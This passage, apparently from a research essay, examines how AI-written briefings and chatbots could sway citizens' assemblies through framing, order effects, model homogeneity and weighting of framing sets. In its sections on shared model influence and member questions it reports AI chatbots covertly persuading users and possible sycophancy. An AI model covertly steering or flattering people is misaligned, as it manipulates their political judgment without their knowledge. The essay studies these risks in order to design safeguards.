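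A meta-analysis by Amsalem and Zoizner (2022), *Real, but Limited*, covers 138 experiments with 64,083 people. On average, framing changed political attitudes by 0.41 standard deviations, close to the 0.36 that Velez and colleagues found for one openly persuasive conversation with a chatbot. If attitudes follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.41 moves the average person to about the 66th percentile of attitudes without framing. The effect was small when people received competing framings. This is good evidence that presenting both sides removes much of the influence a single framing would have, though a small effect can still decide a close vote.

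### Alternating search results

Even if a briefing includes both sides, one has to come first. The clearest demonstration of how much order can matter predates the AI summaries that search engines now put above their results. For *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017) built a mock search engine and recruited 3,600 people, mostly Americans, to research the two main candidates for British prime minister in 2015, David Cameron and Ed Miliband. Everyone had up to 15 minutes to read from the same 30 web pages, 15 favoring each candidate.

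Only the order of the results differed. One group saw them ranked from most pro-Cameron to most pro-Miliband, so the first result favoring Miliband was the 16th, on the third page. Another group saw the reverse order, and a third saw results that alternated between the candidates. Before and after searching, participants said how they would vote. The table covers the 1,200 people who received no warning about the ranking, with 400 in each group.

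| Order of results | Switched to Cameron | Switched to Miliband | Did not switch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pro-Cameron first | 82 | 24 | 294 |
| Pro-Miliband first | 5 | 100 | 295 |
| Alternating | 39 | 52 | 309 |

Epstein and colleagues report that the biased rankings raised the number of votes for the favored candidate by 39.0%, relative to the number of people who already supported that candidate. As a share of everyone who saw a biased ranking, support rose from about 49% to 68%, or 19 percentage points. A banner warning that the ranking was biased cut the 39.0% increase to 22.1%, and adding a label to each result to show which candidate it favored cut it to 13.8%.

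According to Epstein and colleagues, only alternating the results eliminated the effect completely. Everyone in the alternating group saw the same balanced list in the same order. That group was also the experiment's control group, so the study did not compare alternation with other ways of ordering a balanced list, such as shuffling it for each reader.

The table allows a rough comparison with averaging across people. If half the participants had seen the pro-Cameron ranking and half the pro-Miliband one, Miliband would have had a net gain of 4.6 percentage points. With the alternating list, he gained 3.3 points, which is within the range of chance. The totals are similar, as they were for health care. Alternation did not stop people from changing their minds. About 23% of the alternating group switched candidates, in both directions, compared with 26% of those who saw a biased ranking.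 Most participants knew little about Miliband beforehand, so some presumably switched because of what they learned.

Even the biased groups had access to equal numbers of pages from both sides, but many readers never get to the end of a list. Epstein and colleagues cite data from February 2017 in which 88.6% of clicks on search results were on the first page. A long AI briefing with all the arguments in favor at the top could have a similar effect on members who stop reading halfway.

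The effect is probably an upper limit, as Epstein and colleagues acknowledge. They chose the most one-sided pages they could find, and participants had little reason to hold strong opinions about a British election. Assembly members who read all of a two-page briefing would be less affected by its order.

Noticing the slant didn't protect people who had received no warning. About 8% of them commented on the bias, and among those who did, the favored candidate's votes rose by 68%, compared with 37% among those who didn't. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people took the ranking as a sign of the candidate's merit. An organizer therefore can't count on attentive members to correct for an unbalanced briefing.

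Alternation does not fully solve the problem of who comes first. Epstein and colleagues scored their two biased lists at −2.86 and +2.83 and their alternating list at −0.39, a slight lean towards Cameron, probably because a page favoring him was at the top. Starting the list with Cameron for a random half of readers and with Miliband for the rest would balance this out. It would not help if an AI summary above the list took a side, since the summaries Xu and colleagues tested moved attitudes even when the results below them were balanced.

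### First impressions and later reading

Members don't usually read everything in one sitting, and the order of framings can matter more when there is time between them. In the health care experiment, Druckman and colleagues brought participants back for three more weekly sessions. In the last session, people who had started with a single framing read two articles with the opposite framing, so by then they had all read both sides.

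The second and third sessions differed between groups. Some participants read only about nonpolitical topics, such as 3-D movies. Others had 15 minutes to read whatever they liked, or nothing, on a website of 35 articles, four of which used the inequality framing and four the cost framing. A third group had to read more articles with the framing they had started with. The table shows average support at the end.

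| Order of framings | Nothing relevant in between | Free choice in between | First framing repeated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inequality, then costs | 4.47 | 5.19 | 5.40 |
| Costs, then inequality | 5.35 | 3.95 | 3.82 |
| Midpoint of the two orders | 4.91 | 4.57 | 4.61 |
| Both in the first session | 4.98 | 4.52 | 4.71 |

The last framing had more influence if people read nothing relevant in between, but the first had more if they could choose their own reading. Its effect was then almost as strong as if the researchers had made them read more of it. In each session, people who began with the inequality framing chose about one more article on that side than on the other, and people who began with the costs framing favored the other side by slightly less. They also became more certain of their opinions and rated the opposing articles in the last session as less effective than the control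 group rated the articles it read.

People who read both framings in the first session instead chose articles from the two sides about equally in later sessions, and their opinions barely changed. This is a good reason to give assembly members the competing framings together at the start, before they look things up or question a chatbot. A member who has read only about costs will probably ask the chatbot about costs, and the answers would have the same effect as the repeated articles.

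The experiment also shows why randomizing the order is useful. An organizer rarely knows whether the first or the last framing will have the advantage, since this depends on what members do in between. Randomizing works reasonably well in either case. The midpoint of the two orders was 4.91 in one case and 4.57 in the other, while the matching control groups, who read no framing in the first or last session, ended at 4.95 and 4.71. The main caveat is that the opposing framings were three weeks apart, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of swapping two paragraphs on a page. Also, 68% of the nonstudent participants were Democrats, and the issue was in the news. Druckman and colleagues expect people to search less selectively on issues they care less about.

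Two-sided presentation and randomized order therefore complement each other. Suppose that all 100 members of the assembly read both A and B. Of the 25 frame-sensitive members, nine now support the proposal in either order, six oppose it in either order, and ten side with whichever framing they read first. If everyone reads A first, the proposal gets 59 votes and passes. If everyone reads B first, it gets 49 and fails, so whoever sets the order still decides the result. If a separate coin toss sets each member's order, the proposal averages 54 votes and fails only about 1% of the time, compared with 21% when each member reads one framing chosen by coin toss. The average and the risk of failure would be the same if the ten members sided with the framing they read last.

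Under this design, organizers can no longer compare people who read only A with people who read only B. They can compare the two orders to see whether order mattered. To learn how the assembly would have voted after reading A or B alone, they would need to test the single framings on other people.

### What discussion does to framings

Members of an assembly also hear each other's arguments, so someone who has read only framing A may learn about B from a neighbor. Druckman and Nelson (2003), in *Framing and Deliberation*, tested whether such conversation undoes framing effects. Participants read an article about campaign finance reform that stressed either free speech or the influence of special interests. Some then discussed the issue in groups whose members had either all read the same framing or read different ones.

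Conversation eliminated the framing effect in the mixed groups but did not reduce it in groups where everyone had read the same framing. Talking therefore helps only if somebody in the group has read a different framing.

If organizers assign framings by table, everyone at a table sees the same framing, and Druckman and Nelson found that framing effects survive discussion in such groups. Organizers who want discussion to correct for framing should instead mix the framings at every table.

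With two framings, tossing a coin for each person would usually put both at a table. At a table of seven, the chance that everyone has read the same one is 1 in 64. With 14 such tables, there is about a 20% chance that at least one has only one framing, so it is safer to divide the framings as evenly as possible within each table. The more framings there are, the harder it is to include them all at each table. If each of the seven members receives one of five framings at random, a table will be missing one framing on average.

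### Whether members need the same material

Weinberg warned that people who start from different facts will find it harder to reach common ground. At a mixed table, members would spend some of the discussion establishing who has read what. They may suspect each other of making things up when each is accurately repeating a briefing the other has never seen.

The deliberative poll in New Haven gives this objection some support. All 133 participants received the same balanced briefing on both the airport and the sharing of tax revenue between towns. Halfway through, each group had discussed only one of the two issues. According to *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States*, people who had discussed revenue sharing had changed their views on it dramatically, while those who had not yet discussed it had not. Discussing the airport had a smaller effect,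 probably because participants had already heard a lot about it. Over the previous year, the main local newspaper had run 74 articles on the airport and mentioned revenue sharing seven times.

Deliberation also made participants' preferences more likely to be single-peaked, especially on revenue sharing. Preferences are single-peaked when the options can be arranged on a line, such as from no sharing to full sharing, so that each person likes an option less the further it is from their favorite. As *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* notes, this helps avoid cyclical majorities, in which most people prefer X to Y, most prefer Y to Z, and most prefer Z to X. Members may find it harder to agree on such a line if some have read that revenue sharing is about fairness between towns and others that it is about local control.

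However, the poll doesn't show that the shared briefing was necessary, since every group had one. Its results could even suggest that the briefing matters less than the discussion, although an unchanged average doesn't prove that the briefing had no influence.

The reply to the objection is that varied briefings give a group more considerations to discuss. If everyone in the group reads the same briefing with three arguments, the group starts with three. If the members read four different briefings with three arguments each, the group could start with as many as twelve. This fits Druckman and Nelson's finding, but it depends on members remembering what they read and being willing to raise it. An argument that only one shy member has read may never come up. The organizers could avoid that risk by giving everyone all twelve arguments, so splitting them up makes sense only if twelve are too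 many for each person to read.

The objection therefore seems strong if each member gets only a single emphasis framing, but weak if everyone gets the same arguments in different orders, because nothing is withheld. If the material is too long for everyone to read in full, organizers could give all members a common set of facts and the main competing framings, in randomized order, and divide only the additional reading among the people at each table. They should tell members that the additional reading differs, and make every version available at the table when the discussion starts, so that anyone can check what a neighbor has read.

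## What every AI-written version has in common

A member who sees every version of a briefing can find in one what another leaves out, but not what they all leave out. When one AI system writes all the versions, they may all omit the same facts, draw evidence from the same few sources, and lean toward the same side. All of this contributes to the common lean *c*, which stays in the average however the organizers shuffle the versions.

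*DOCKET* (2026), a test of AI feedback on proposed US regulations, gives an example of what AI models can all leave out. Only 0.8% of the models' claims were based on personal experience, while about 60% were about procedure, compared with 16% of people's claims. If an AI system with the same tendency wrote ten framings of an airport expansion, the one about noise might cite decibel limits and consultation periods, and none of the ten might describe being woken by a plane at four in the morning. The organizers would probably notice the gap only if they compared the framings with outside material, such as letters from residents.

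*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025) found that people who talked to a partisan model were more likely to adopt opinions that matched its bias, even when they belonged to the opposite party. The model's effects on the two parties therefore didn't offset each other. Knowing more about AI was only weakly associated with a smaller effect.

### Six models with similar effects

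The experiment by Hewitt and colleagues, in which people discussed 65 policy proposals with six AI models, is good evidence that different companies' models can lean the same way. The discussions averaged only ten minutes and 6.6 messages from the participant, but individual answers moved by an average of 0.94 points on a scale from 0 to 10 for questions about US policy, and 1.30 points for questions about how chatbots should behave.

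Hewitt and colleagues grouped the proposals into twelve topics and tested each topic for differences between the models. Only one, US emissions targets, showed a significant difference (p = 0.01). With twelve tests, at least one result that strong would turn up by chance about 11% of the time. But participants rated DeepSeek V3.1 as accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and gave GPT-5 lower marks on most of these. So organizers can't tell how a model will influence members from how much members like it.

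The experiment was better at ruling out large differences between models than small ones. Only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model, so the experiment might have missed a difference of a few points, which could decide a close vote.

The shared influence may also be good. For each proposal, Hewitt and colleagues compared the average change after the AI discussions with the average change in one of four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. The two changes tended to go in the same direction, while the control group showed no such pattern. In the running example, *c* is +2.5 points. If a vetted briefing and a discussion among people would also have raised support by about 2.5 points, those points may reflect what members learned, in which case removing them would make the result worse.

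But this is only a tendency across many proposals, and an assembly needs to know about the one it is voting on. Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* adds that a model could move people in the right direction for the wrong reasons, for instance by giving faulty arguments or only one side. The deliberative polls aren't a perfect standard either, because experts choose what goes into the polls' briefing materials.

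In the polls, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points, but after the AI discussions it was practically unchanged. Hewitt and colleagues suspect sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, but they didn't test this. If they are right, an average shift could look healthy even though each side came away with its own views confirmed.

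### Whether several models give real variety

An organizer could use versions written by several companies' models. This helps to the extent that the models lean in different directions. Suppose briefings from three models add six, four and two points to a proposal's support. If a third of the members read each model's briefings, the average increase is still four points. Adding a fourth model whose briefings reduce support by four points, and dividing the members equally among all four, would lower the average increase to two points.

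*Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (Vega-Barbas, Mora-Valenciano and colleagues, 2026) measured how much variety a panel of models produces. It used psychotherapy cases because a therapist can defend several readings of the same case, so models should disagree here if they disagree anywhere. The fifteen invented cases were each 150 to 200 words long, written in Spanish, and contained no diagnosis. Sixteen models from ten families interpreted each case 30 times, writing 600 to 800 words and choosing from a list of ten therapeutic approaches. This produced 7,082 usable texts.

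The measure was the Vendi Score, which estimates how many distinct texts a collection is worth. A computer first converts each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculates the similarity of every pair, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The next step is to find the eigenvalues of the table of similarities, which show how far the texts vary along separate dimensions, and to divide them by the number of texts so that they add up to one. If the results are *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the score is

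exp(−Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*)

Sixteen identical texts score 1 and sixteen unrelated texts score 16. Two texts with a similarity of 0.9 have *p* values of 0.95 and 0.05 and score 1.22.

The sixteen models scored 1.69 on average. When Vega-Barbas and colleagues took sixteen texts by a single model on the same case, the average was 1.43. Using sixteen models therefore added only about as much variety as a quarter of an extra text. The true gain is probably somewhat larger, because the single model's runs listed the ten approaches in different orders, which would have made its texts more varied.

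The score of 1.69 is less bad than it sounds, because texts about the same case in the same format will always resemble each other. Sixteen texts with a similarity of 0.8 between every pair would score only 2.7. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) drew a similar objection. It reported average similarities of 71% to 82% between different models' answers to open-ended questions, and took this as evidence that different models produce similar ideas. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) replied that 20% to 32% of pairs of answers to the same prompt exceed 0.8 even when the answers express different ideas. Pairs in the original paper exceeded 0.8 two or three times as often, so the objection accounts for some of the similarity but perhaps not all of it.

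The comparison with a single model is therefore more informative than the distance from sixteen. It would also help to know how sixteen human therapists would score on the same task. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026), which covers 23 models and 13 languages, did include a human comparison, and found that one model's answers cluster more tightly than different people's in every language. Answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.857, compared with 0.750 for answers from different models. So switching models adds variety, but less than you would expect from the number of models.

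Organizers can't easily pick a diverse panel by reputation. In an earlier panel of three models, GPT-4o was furthest from the others in 67% of runs, but among the sixteen it was furthest in only 20%. Size wasn't a reliable guide either, since the smaller model differed more from the rest of the panel in two families and the larger one did in two others. Telling the models to write different things may work better, since *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* found that prompting reliably increases the measured variety. Organizers could also add versions by human writers, though someone would have to choose the writers.

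More varied text doesn't guarantee that the influences cancel. A briefing about noise and one about the climate have little in common as texts, but both may turn people against an airport. The Vendi Score also didn't rise for the cases that the team's psychotherapist designed to allow several readings, and Vega-Barbas and colleagues can't tell whether the problem is the score or the cases.

### The order in which the AI reads

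An AI system usually reads source material, such as expert testimony or the members' own comments, before it writes for members. The order of this material may give some sources an advantage. Three studies from 2025 differ on how much the order matters.

Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash write neutral overviews of 40 sets of three news articles about abortion. Each set had one article in favor of abortion rights, one against and one neutral, and the model wrote one overview for each of the six possible orders. The overviews were closer in meaning to whichever article came first, while second and third place were equivalent. The effect was modest and was not statistically significant on measures of shared wording and factual consistency.

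Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, found that how well AI summaries of 50 European Parliament debates represented a speaker often depended on when that person spoke. They had another model reconstruct each speaker's contribution from the summary alone, then compared the reconstruction with the original speech. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 represented early speakers best. Two small models, Gemma 3 and Phi-4, favored late speakers and left out many of those in the middle entirely. GPT-5 showed no visible pattern, although a regression detected a slight advantage for early speakers.

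*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-30B on 500 and 1,000 public comments about tariffs and about AI in people's lives. A comment's position in the list did not consistently affect how well the summary represented it.

The studies may disagree partly because they used different material. Many of the 1,000 comments make the same point, so a summary can represent a comment that the model barely used. Cunningham and colleagues scored each named speaker separately, so nobody else's speech could make up for an omission. The models also differed, and the study of comments relied on an automatic judge whose ratings agree only moderately with people's, so that study could have missed a small effect. The safest course for an organizer is to run the assembly's own material through the chosen model in several orders and compare the results.

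Shuffling the inputs helps when a model treats contributions differently depending on their position and the organizers produce more than one summary. Suppose a model covers only the first 20 of 100 comments. One shuffle gives every comment the same 20% chance of inclusion but still leaves out 80 comments. If the organizers produce ten summaries and reshuffle before each, a comment has an 89% chance of appearing in at least one. The same applies to briefings. If a model writes every version from sources in one fixed order, any advantage for the first source is part of *c*. If the organizers reshuffle the sources before each version, different sources get that advantage and it mostly averages out.

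Shuffling also helps when an AI system compares two texts, for example to choose the better of two draft briefings. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four models each judged 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders. When the models had to name a winner, swapping the order reversed the verdict in 24% of pairs for the most consistent model and 53% for the least. An organizer can ask in both orders and treat a reversed verdict as a tie.

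However, shuffling can't correct a bias that depends on what a contribution contains. Cunningham and colleagues found that some models' summaries included more of what left-of-center parties had said. For Phi-4, this bias became measurable only after they reduced the order effect, because the original summaries left out too many speakers of every party. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* found that summaries by all 18 models it tested represented unusual opinions less well than common ones. If a model leaves out a comment because few people share the view, it will do so wherever the comment appears.

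Organizers who want one good summary don't have to rely on shuffling. Cunningham and colleagues found that telling the models to give all speakers equal attention had no significant effect on the order bias. Summarizing each speech separately, then combining the issues, positions, arguments and proposals in turn before writing the final text, reduced the bias in all five models, although differences between languages and parties remained.

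### How summaries change the tone

A summary can cover every part of its source and still change the framing. For *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues had four models summarize 1,000 product reviews and 1,000 news interviews. Another model then labeled each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. The summary's label differed from the original's in about 22% of cases. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* gives a figure of 26.5% for the later published version, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025). That version also found that about 10% of summaries relied too heavily on the earlier part of the source.

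When GPT-3.5-turbo summarized product reviews, the sentiment label changed in 16% of cases, and in 11% it went from positive or negative to neutral. Averaging over several summaries could offset errors in opposite directions, but it can't restore strong feeling that every summary has toned down. If residents are furious about night flights and every version of the briefing says they have "concerns", participants will all underestimate the opposition.

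The published version also tested the effect on 70 people. They said they would buy a product 52% of the time after reading an original review and 84% of the time after reading an AI summary. The difference is large, but the sample was small, and a summary is easier to read as well as different in tone. The result also isn't what one would expect if summaries mainly toned reviews down, so a text labeled "neutral" may not have a neutral effect. The models in the earlier version are now old, and newer ones may stay closer to the source.

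### When members can ask questions

A fixed briefing keeps the framing that the organizers assigned. In a conversation, that framing may fade, because a member who has read about costs can ask the model about benefits. But all the answers come from the same model, so its own lean can have more influence as the assigned framing fades.

Suppose the members in the running example question a chatbot after reading A or B, and its answers halve the difference between the two groups and raise average support by five points.

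| | Before the chat | After the chat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Support among readers of A | 65% | 63.75% |
| Support among readers of B | 40% | 51.25% |
| Difference between the groups | 25 points | 12.5 points |
| Average support | 52.5% | 57.5% |
| Common lean *c* | 2.5 points | 7.5 points |

*c* has tripled, and the proposal now has majority support in both groups. But the difference between the groups has shrunk, so an organizer who compares them might wrongly conclude that the chatbot had reduced the AI's influence.

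How much a chatbot's lean matters depends on whether the conversation gets to the subject. This is the main lesson of Velez and colleagues' field experiment on a universal basic income. Eight weeks of covert arguments moved views by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a question about a payment of $1,500 a month, these effects correspond to about 1 and 21 percentage points, and the 1-point effect was not statistically significant.

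The covert chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. This rarity only partly explains its weak influence, because the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations even among people who encountered the arguments. The passages about the policy were short, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 for the open chatbot. A passing remark during a chat about household bills seems to persuade much less than a sustained discussion.

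But an argument isn't weak just because the instructions behind it are hidden. Hidden instructions had a clear effect in the researchers' social media test, which paid participants to discuss the subject. An assembly's chatbot is in a similar position because the organizers ask every member to discuss the proposal with it. A slight bias in that chatbot could matter more than a strong one in an assistant that members use for recipes and travel plans.

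Safeguards are therefore most useful in the official briefing and chatbot. Members' private use of AI is harder to assess. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis in which elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026. Assembly members have an unusual reason to ask AI about their topic between sessions, so they would probably do it much more often, and organizers cannot randomize what they read at home.

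Organizers could keep randomizing after the official chatbot's opening message. For example, the chatbot could put costs first in every answer for half the members and benefits first for the rest. This would balance the order throughout the conversation without withholding either side. Having half the chatbots argue for the proposal and half against it would be riskier, because each member would rely on a one-sided adviser. Neither method would add a fact that the model leaves out of all its answers.

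Organizers also need to examine the chatbot's answers. Velez and colleagues note that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outside auditors can look for it by sending the same questions repeatedly and checking whether the answers become more political. Before an assembly meets, organizers could put the questions members are likely to ask to every version of the chatbot, then have supporters and opponents of the proposal mark what is missing. Organizers would be unwise to leave this to the members, because in the field experiment, people whose chatbot was covertly arguing with them rated it as only 0.13 standard deviations more likely to be trying to persuade them, a difference far too small to detect in an assembly of 100.

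## Who chooses the framings, their weights and the draw

Even if an AI system writes varied versions, somebody has to decide which ones members can receive and how often. Randomizing removes the power to choose one framing for everyone, but whoever assembles the set of framings can still influence the result.

### Weights and near-copies

In the running example, average support is 40 + 25*w* percent, where *w* is the weight of framing A, so it exceeds 50% only if *w* exceeds 0.4. Suppose somebody adds a third text that makes B's argument in slightly different words and has the same effect on readers as B. If the organizers give all three texts equal weight, A's weight falls from a half to a third and the proposal loses its majority. The table shows what happens in the assembly of 100 with a separate random draw for each member.

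| Framing set, with equal weights | Average support | Chance that the proposal fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 52.5% | 21% |
| A, B and a near-copy of B | 48.3% | 82% |
| A, a near-copy of A, and B | 56.7% | under 1% |

Giving each framing an equal chance favors whichever side has more texts in the set, even if nobody lies or tampers with the draw. Adding a single text shifts the average less in a larger set, but an AI system can write dozens of variants in minutes. If a set has ten versions of A and ten of B, adding five more versions of B is enough to bring average support down to 50%.

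One remedy is to group the texts that make the same argument, give each group equal weight, and divide that weight among the texts in the group. A near-copy of B then shares B's weight, and average support returns to 52.5%. But somebody has to decide which texts make the same argument, and people can reasonably disagree about that. The organizers could avoid the question by grouping texts by their effect on votes, but then they would be choosing the result more or less directly.

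Survey researchers have a similar problem with conjoint experiments, in which people choose between invented profiles, such as two candidates for office, whose characteristics the researcher picks at random. The usual measure is the average marginal component effect. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines this as the change in the probability that people choose a profile when one characteristic changes, averaged over the distribution of the other characteristics. The result can therefore depend on how often each combination of characteristics appears.

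Most researchers give every option the same probability. De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai, in *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, found that 88% of the conjoint articles in political science journals between 2014 and 2018 did so, and that fewer than 4% gave a theoretical reason for their choice in the main text. They reanalyzed an experiment by Ono and Burden in which 1,583 people each judged ten pairs of candidates. With equal weights, being a woman made practically no difference to a candidate for Congress (−0.09 percentage points). When de la Cuesta and colleagues reweighted the profiles to resemble real members of Congress, Republican women had a disadvantage and Democratic women had an advantage.

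Reweighting made little difference for presidential candidates, because the effect of gender hardly depended on their other characteristics. Similarly, the choice of *w* matters only if framings A and B affect votes differently, because otherwise any value of *w* would give the same average.

Researchers can look up what members of Congress are like, but there is no comparable list of framings in their correct proportions, so organizers can't use de la Cuesta and colleagues' solution. They could weight each framing by how often it appears in the news, but that would favor whichever side is better at getting press coverage.

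### How much the choice can matter

Voting advice websites are good evidence of how much the contents of a set can matter. Someone has to choose 30 or more political statements for each site, which asks users whether they agree with them and then names the party whose positions best match their answers.

*Voting Aid Applications and the Effect of Statement Selection* (Walgrave, Nuytemans and Pepermans, 2009) examines a Belgian voting aid site for the 2007 election. Political scientists from four universities had prepared 50 statements, balanced by topic and direction, and the parties had accepted them. The site needed only 36. Because a random sample of 1,000 Belgians had answered all 50, Walgrave and colleagues could calculate which party each person would have matched under any selection of 36. They tested 500,000 random selections out of about 937 billion possible ones.

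| Party or alliance | Lowest share of advice | Average share | Highest share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Christian Democrats (CD&V-N-VA) | 5% | 16.0% | 32% |
| Far right (Vlaams Belang) | 4% | 12.5% | 26% |
| Liberals (VLD-Vivant) | 0.3% | 6.8% | 23% |

A random selection would rarely come close to these extremes. About 95% of the selections gave the Christian Democrats between 8% and 24% of the advice. But someone with the survey results could search for a selection near either end, using only statements that the experts and parties had already accepted. Vetting each framing separately therefore doesn't prevent a lopsided set.

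Random selection also can't correct a bias in the list it draws from. With 36 statements drawn at random from a list of 50, the Socialist alliance received 39.2% of the advice on average, although it won only 16.3% of the vote in 2007. This doesn't prove that the list was biased, because people also vote for reasons other than policy.

The exact wording seems to matter less than the selection. Before the 2014 municipal election in Utrecht, the Netherlands, a voting advice site randomly assigned visitors to different versions, which all the parties had approved. *Positive vs. Negative* (Holleman, Kamoen and colleagues, 2016) compared positive and negative wordings of 16 statements among 31,112 users. For example, one version said that the most polluting cars should be "allowed" in the city center, and another that they should be "banned". With negative words such as "ban", users were slightly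 more favorable to the statement's subject, averaging 3.08 on a five-point scale compared with 3.03. The difference was about 0.15 points among the least politically sophisticated users and close to zero among the most sophisticated.

The same experiment varied the heading above a statement. A proposal to raise parking charges, for example, appeared under either "Nature and environment", a left-wing heading, or "Mobility", a right-wing one. *Voting wiser* (van de Pol, 2016) found that right-wing headings moved answers an average of 0.01 points to the right. The headings had a detectable effect on five of 17 statements, once in the opposite direction from what van de Pol expected.

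Neither Dutch study measured the effect on the advice people received, and many users may not have noticed the headings. A framing has many more opportunities to influence people in a full briefing. Still, organizers should probably worry more about which considerations are included in the set than about small differences in wording.

### Houston's affirmative action referendum

Wording may have mattered much more in Houston in 1997. Edward Blum and more than 20,000 other voters petitioned to amend the city's charter so that Houston could not "discriminate against, or grant preferential treatment to" anyone because of race or sex in public jobs and contracts. The city council instead asked voters whether to "end the use of Affirmative Action for women and minorities", and they voted no by 55% to 45%. As Bartels notes, the legal effect was the same under either wording, and most observers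 seem to have believed that the original would have passed.

Blum sued, and in 1999 a trial judge voided the result and ordered a new election for the following January. That December the Fourteenth Court of Appeals reversed the ruling in *Brown v. Blum* (1999) and reinstated the result. Blum had submitted news reports of polls in which voters tended to support "affirmative action" but oppose "preferences". The court accepted that wording might decide such referendums, but held that the legal question was whether voters had fair notice of what the measure was, not whether the wording had influenced their attitudes. Texas law leaves the choice of wording to the city, so the judges would let the result stand even if the wording had changed it.

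If Houston had printed each wording on half the ballots, the amendment would have passed only if more than 55% of people who read the petition's wording had supported it. With a whole city voting, the chance assignment of wordings would hardly have affected the result. But Blum had also proposed two other wordings to the council. One would have replaced racial preferences with a program based on economic disadvantage, and the other mentioned both "preferential treatment" and "Affirmative Action". If the ballots had used all four wordings equally often, the city's version would have counted for only a quarter of the result, and the other three would have needed to average just 52% support. With randomization, the dispute would probably have been about which wordings to include instead of which one to use.

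Courts can do more if objections come early. In 2015 the Houston council wrote a ballot question asking voters whether to repeal an anti-discrimination ordinance. *Court Rules Houston's Anti-Discrimination Law Requires Voter OK* (The Texas Tribune, 2015) reports that the Texas Supreme Court ordered the city to reword the question so that people could vote directly for or against the ordinance. Justia's *In re Williams* explains that the challengers went to court two days after the council adopted the wording, while there was still time to revise it. An assembly's organizers therefore have good reason to publish the framing set well before anyone reads a briefing.

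### What a planner needs to know

Someone who controls only the order of the options can also influence a vote. In *Anchor-proofness in Voting*, Fioravanti and Terzopoulou (2026) study approval voting, in which people approve as many options as they like and the option with the most approvals wins. In their model, each voter has a fixed ranking of the options and finds some of them acceptable. Voters see the options one at a time and approve an option only if it is acceptable and they prefer it to everything they have already seen. An acceptable option therefore loses a voter's approval if it appears after one the voter prefers. Fioravanti and Terzopoulou cite research in which evaluators rated candidates lower if they had also seen stronger ones.

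In their example, five voters find both *a* and *b* acceptable, but two prefer *a* and three prefer *b*. The table's last row extends the example to the remaining case.

| Order | Approvals for *a* | Approvals for *b* | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone sees their favorite first | 2 | 3 | *b* |
| Everyone sees *a* first | 5 | 3 | *a* |
| Everyone sees *b* first | 2 | 5 | *b* |

When everyone sees *a* first, the three who prefer *b* approve *a* before they reach *b*, then approve *b* too. The two who prefer *a* approve only *a*.

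If the planner tosses a separate coin to set each voter's order, *b* wins half the time, *a* wins 19% of the time, and they tie the remaining 31%. A single toss for everyone gives each option a 50% chance of winning. Individual randomization therefore helps the option that most voters prefer, but doesn't guarantee that it wins.

Fioravanti and Terzopoulou prove that no voting rule based on approvals is immune to order, except a constant rule, which gives the same result however people vote. Their proof starts from the fact that any other rule must give different results for some two sets of ballots. If one set is changed into the other one voter at a time, the result must change at some step. At that step, one voter changes the result by switching from some ballot P to another ballot Q while everyone else's ballot stays the same.

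Suppose P and Q share an option that is this voter's favorite, and the voter finds every option acceptable. The planner can produce ballot P by showing the voter the other options in P from worst to best, then the favorite, then everything else. The voter approves every option up to and including the favorite, and nothing after it. The same method produces Q, so order alone changes the result. If P and Q share no option, a ballot that approves everything in either of them overlaps with both. Its result must differ from P's or Q's, so the planner can switch between it and the ballot whose result differs.

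Order doesn't affect the result of every vote. In the model, an option that 60 of 100 members like best wins in any order, provided fewer than 60 members find any other option acceptable.

The planner also needs some information. Fioravanti and Terzopoulou call a rule manipulable if the planner can find an order that, given what they know, is never worse for them than any other order and is sometimes better. Under approval voting, a planner who knows nothing about the voters can't find such an order. But knowing how many voters find each option acceptable can be enough, even without knowing which voters do. Suppose the planner wants option X to win and knows that all 100 members find X acceptable, while 99 find each of the other options acceptable. If everyone sees X first, everyone approves it, and no other option can get more than 99 approvals.

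An opinion poll could provide totals like these, and an AI system that has discussed the proposal with the members might have much more information. But the proof shows only that totals are enough in some cases, and real voters won't follow the model's rule so strictly.

Fioravanti and Terzopoulou doubt that randomizing is a satisfactory solution. In elections, it may raise concerns about transparency, legitimacy and treating voters uniformly. They also argue that a procedure may need to be robust every time, not just on average, as the 19% chance that *a* wins illustrates. But their results on information count in favor of randomizing, because a planner who must draw the orders at random can't use a poll. They suggest that a random scheme could give better odds to orders that place objectively superior options earlier. This would return power to the planner unless everyone already agreed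 on which options were superior.

### Who could control the framing set

The organizers run the event and have to answer for it, so they are the obvious people to choose the framings. They may also want a particular result, and can make it more likely by adding near-copies of framings that favor it or leaving out an awkward argument. The temptation is greatest after a pretest, when they know how much support each framing produces and can work out which weights would make the proposal pass. The organizers could have a separate team run the pretest, and could publish the weights and the rule for replacing framings before it begins.

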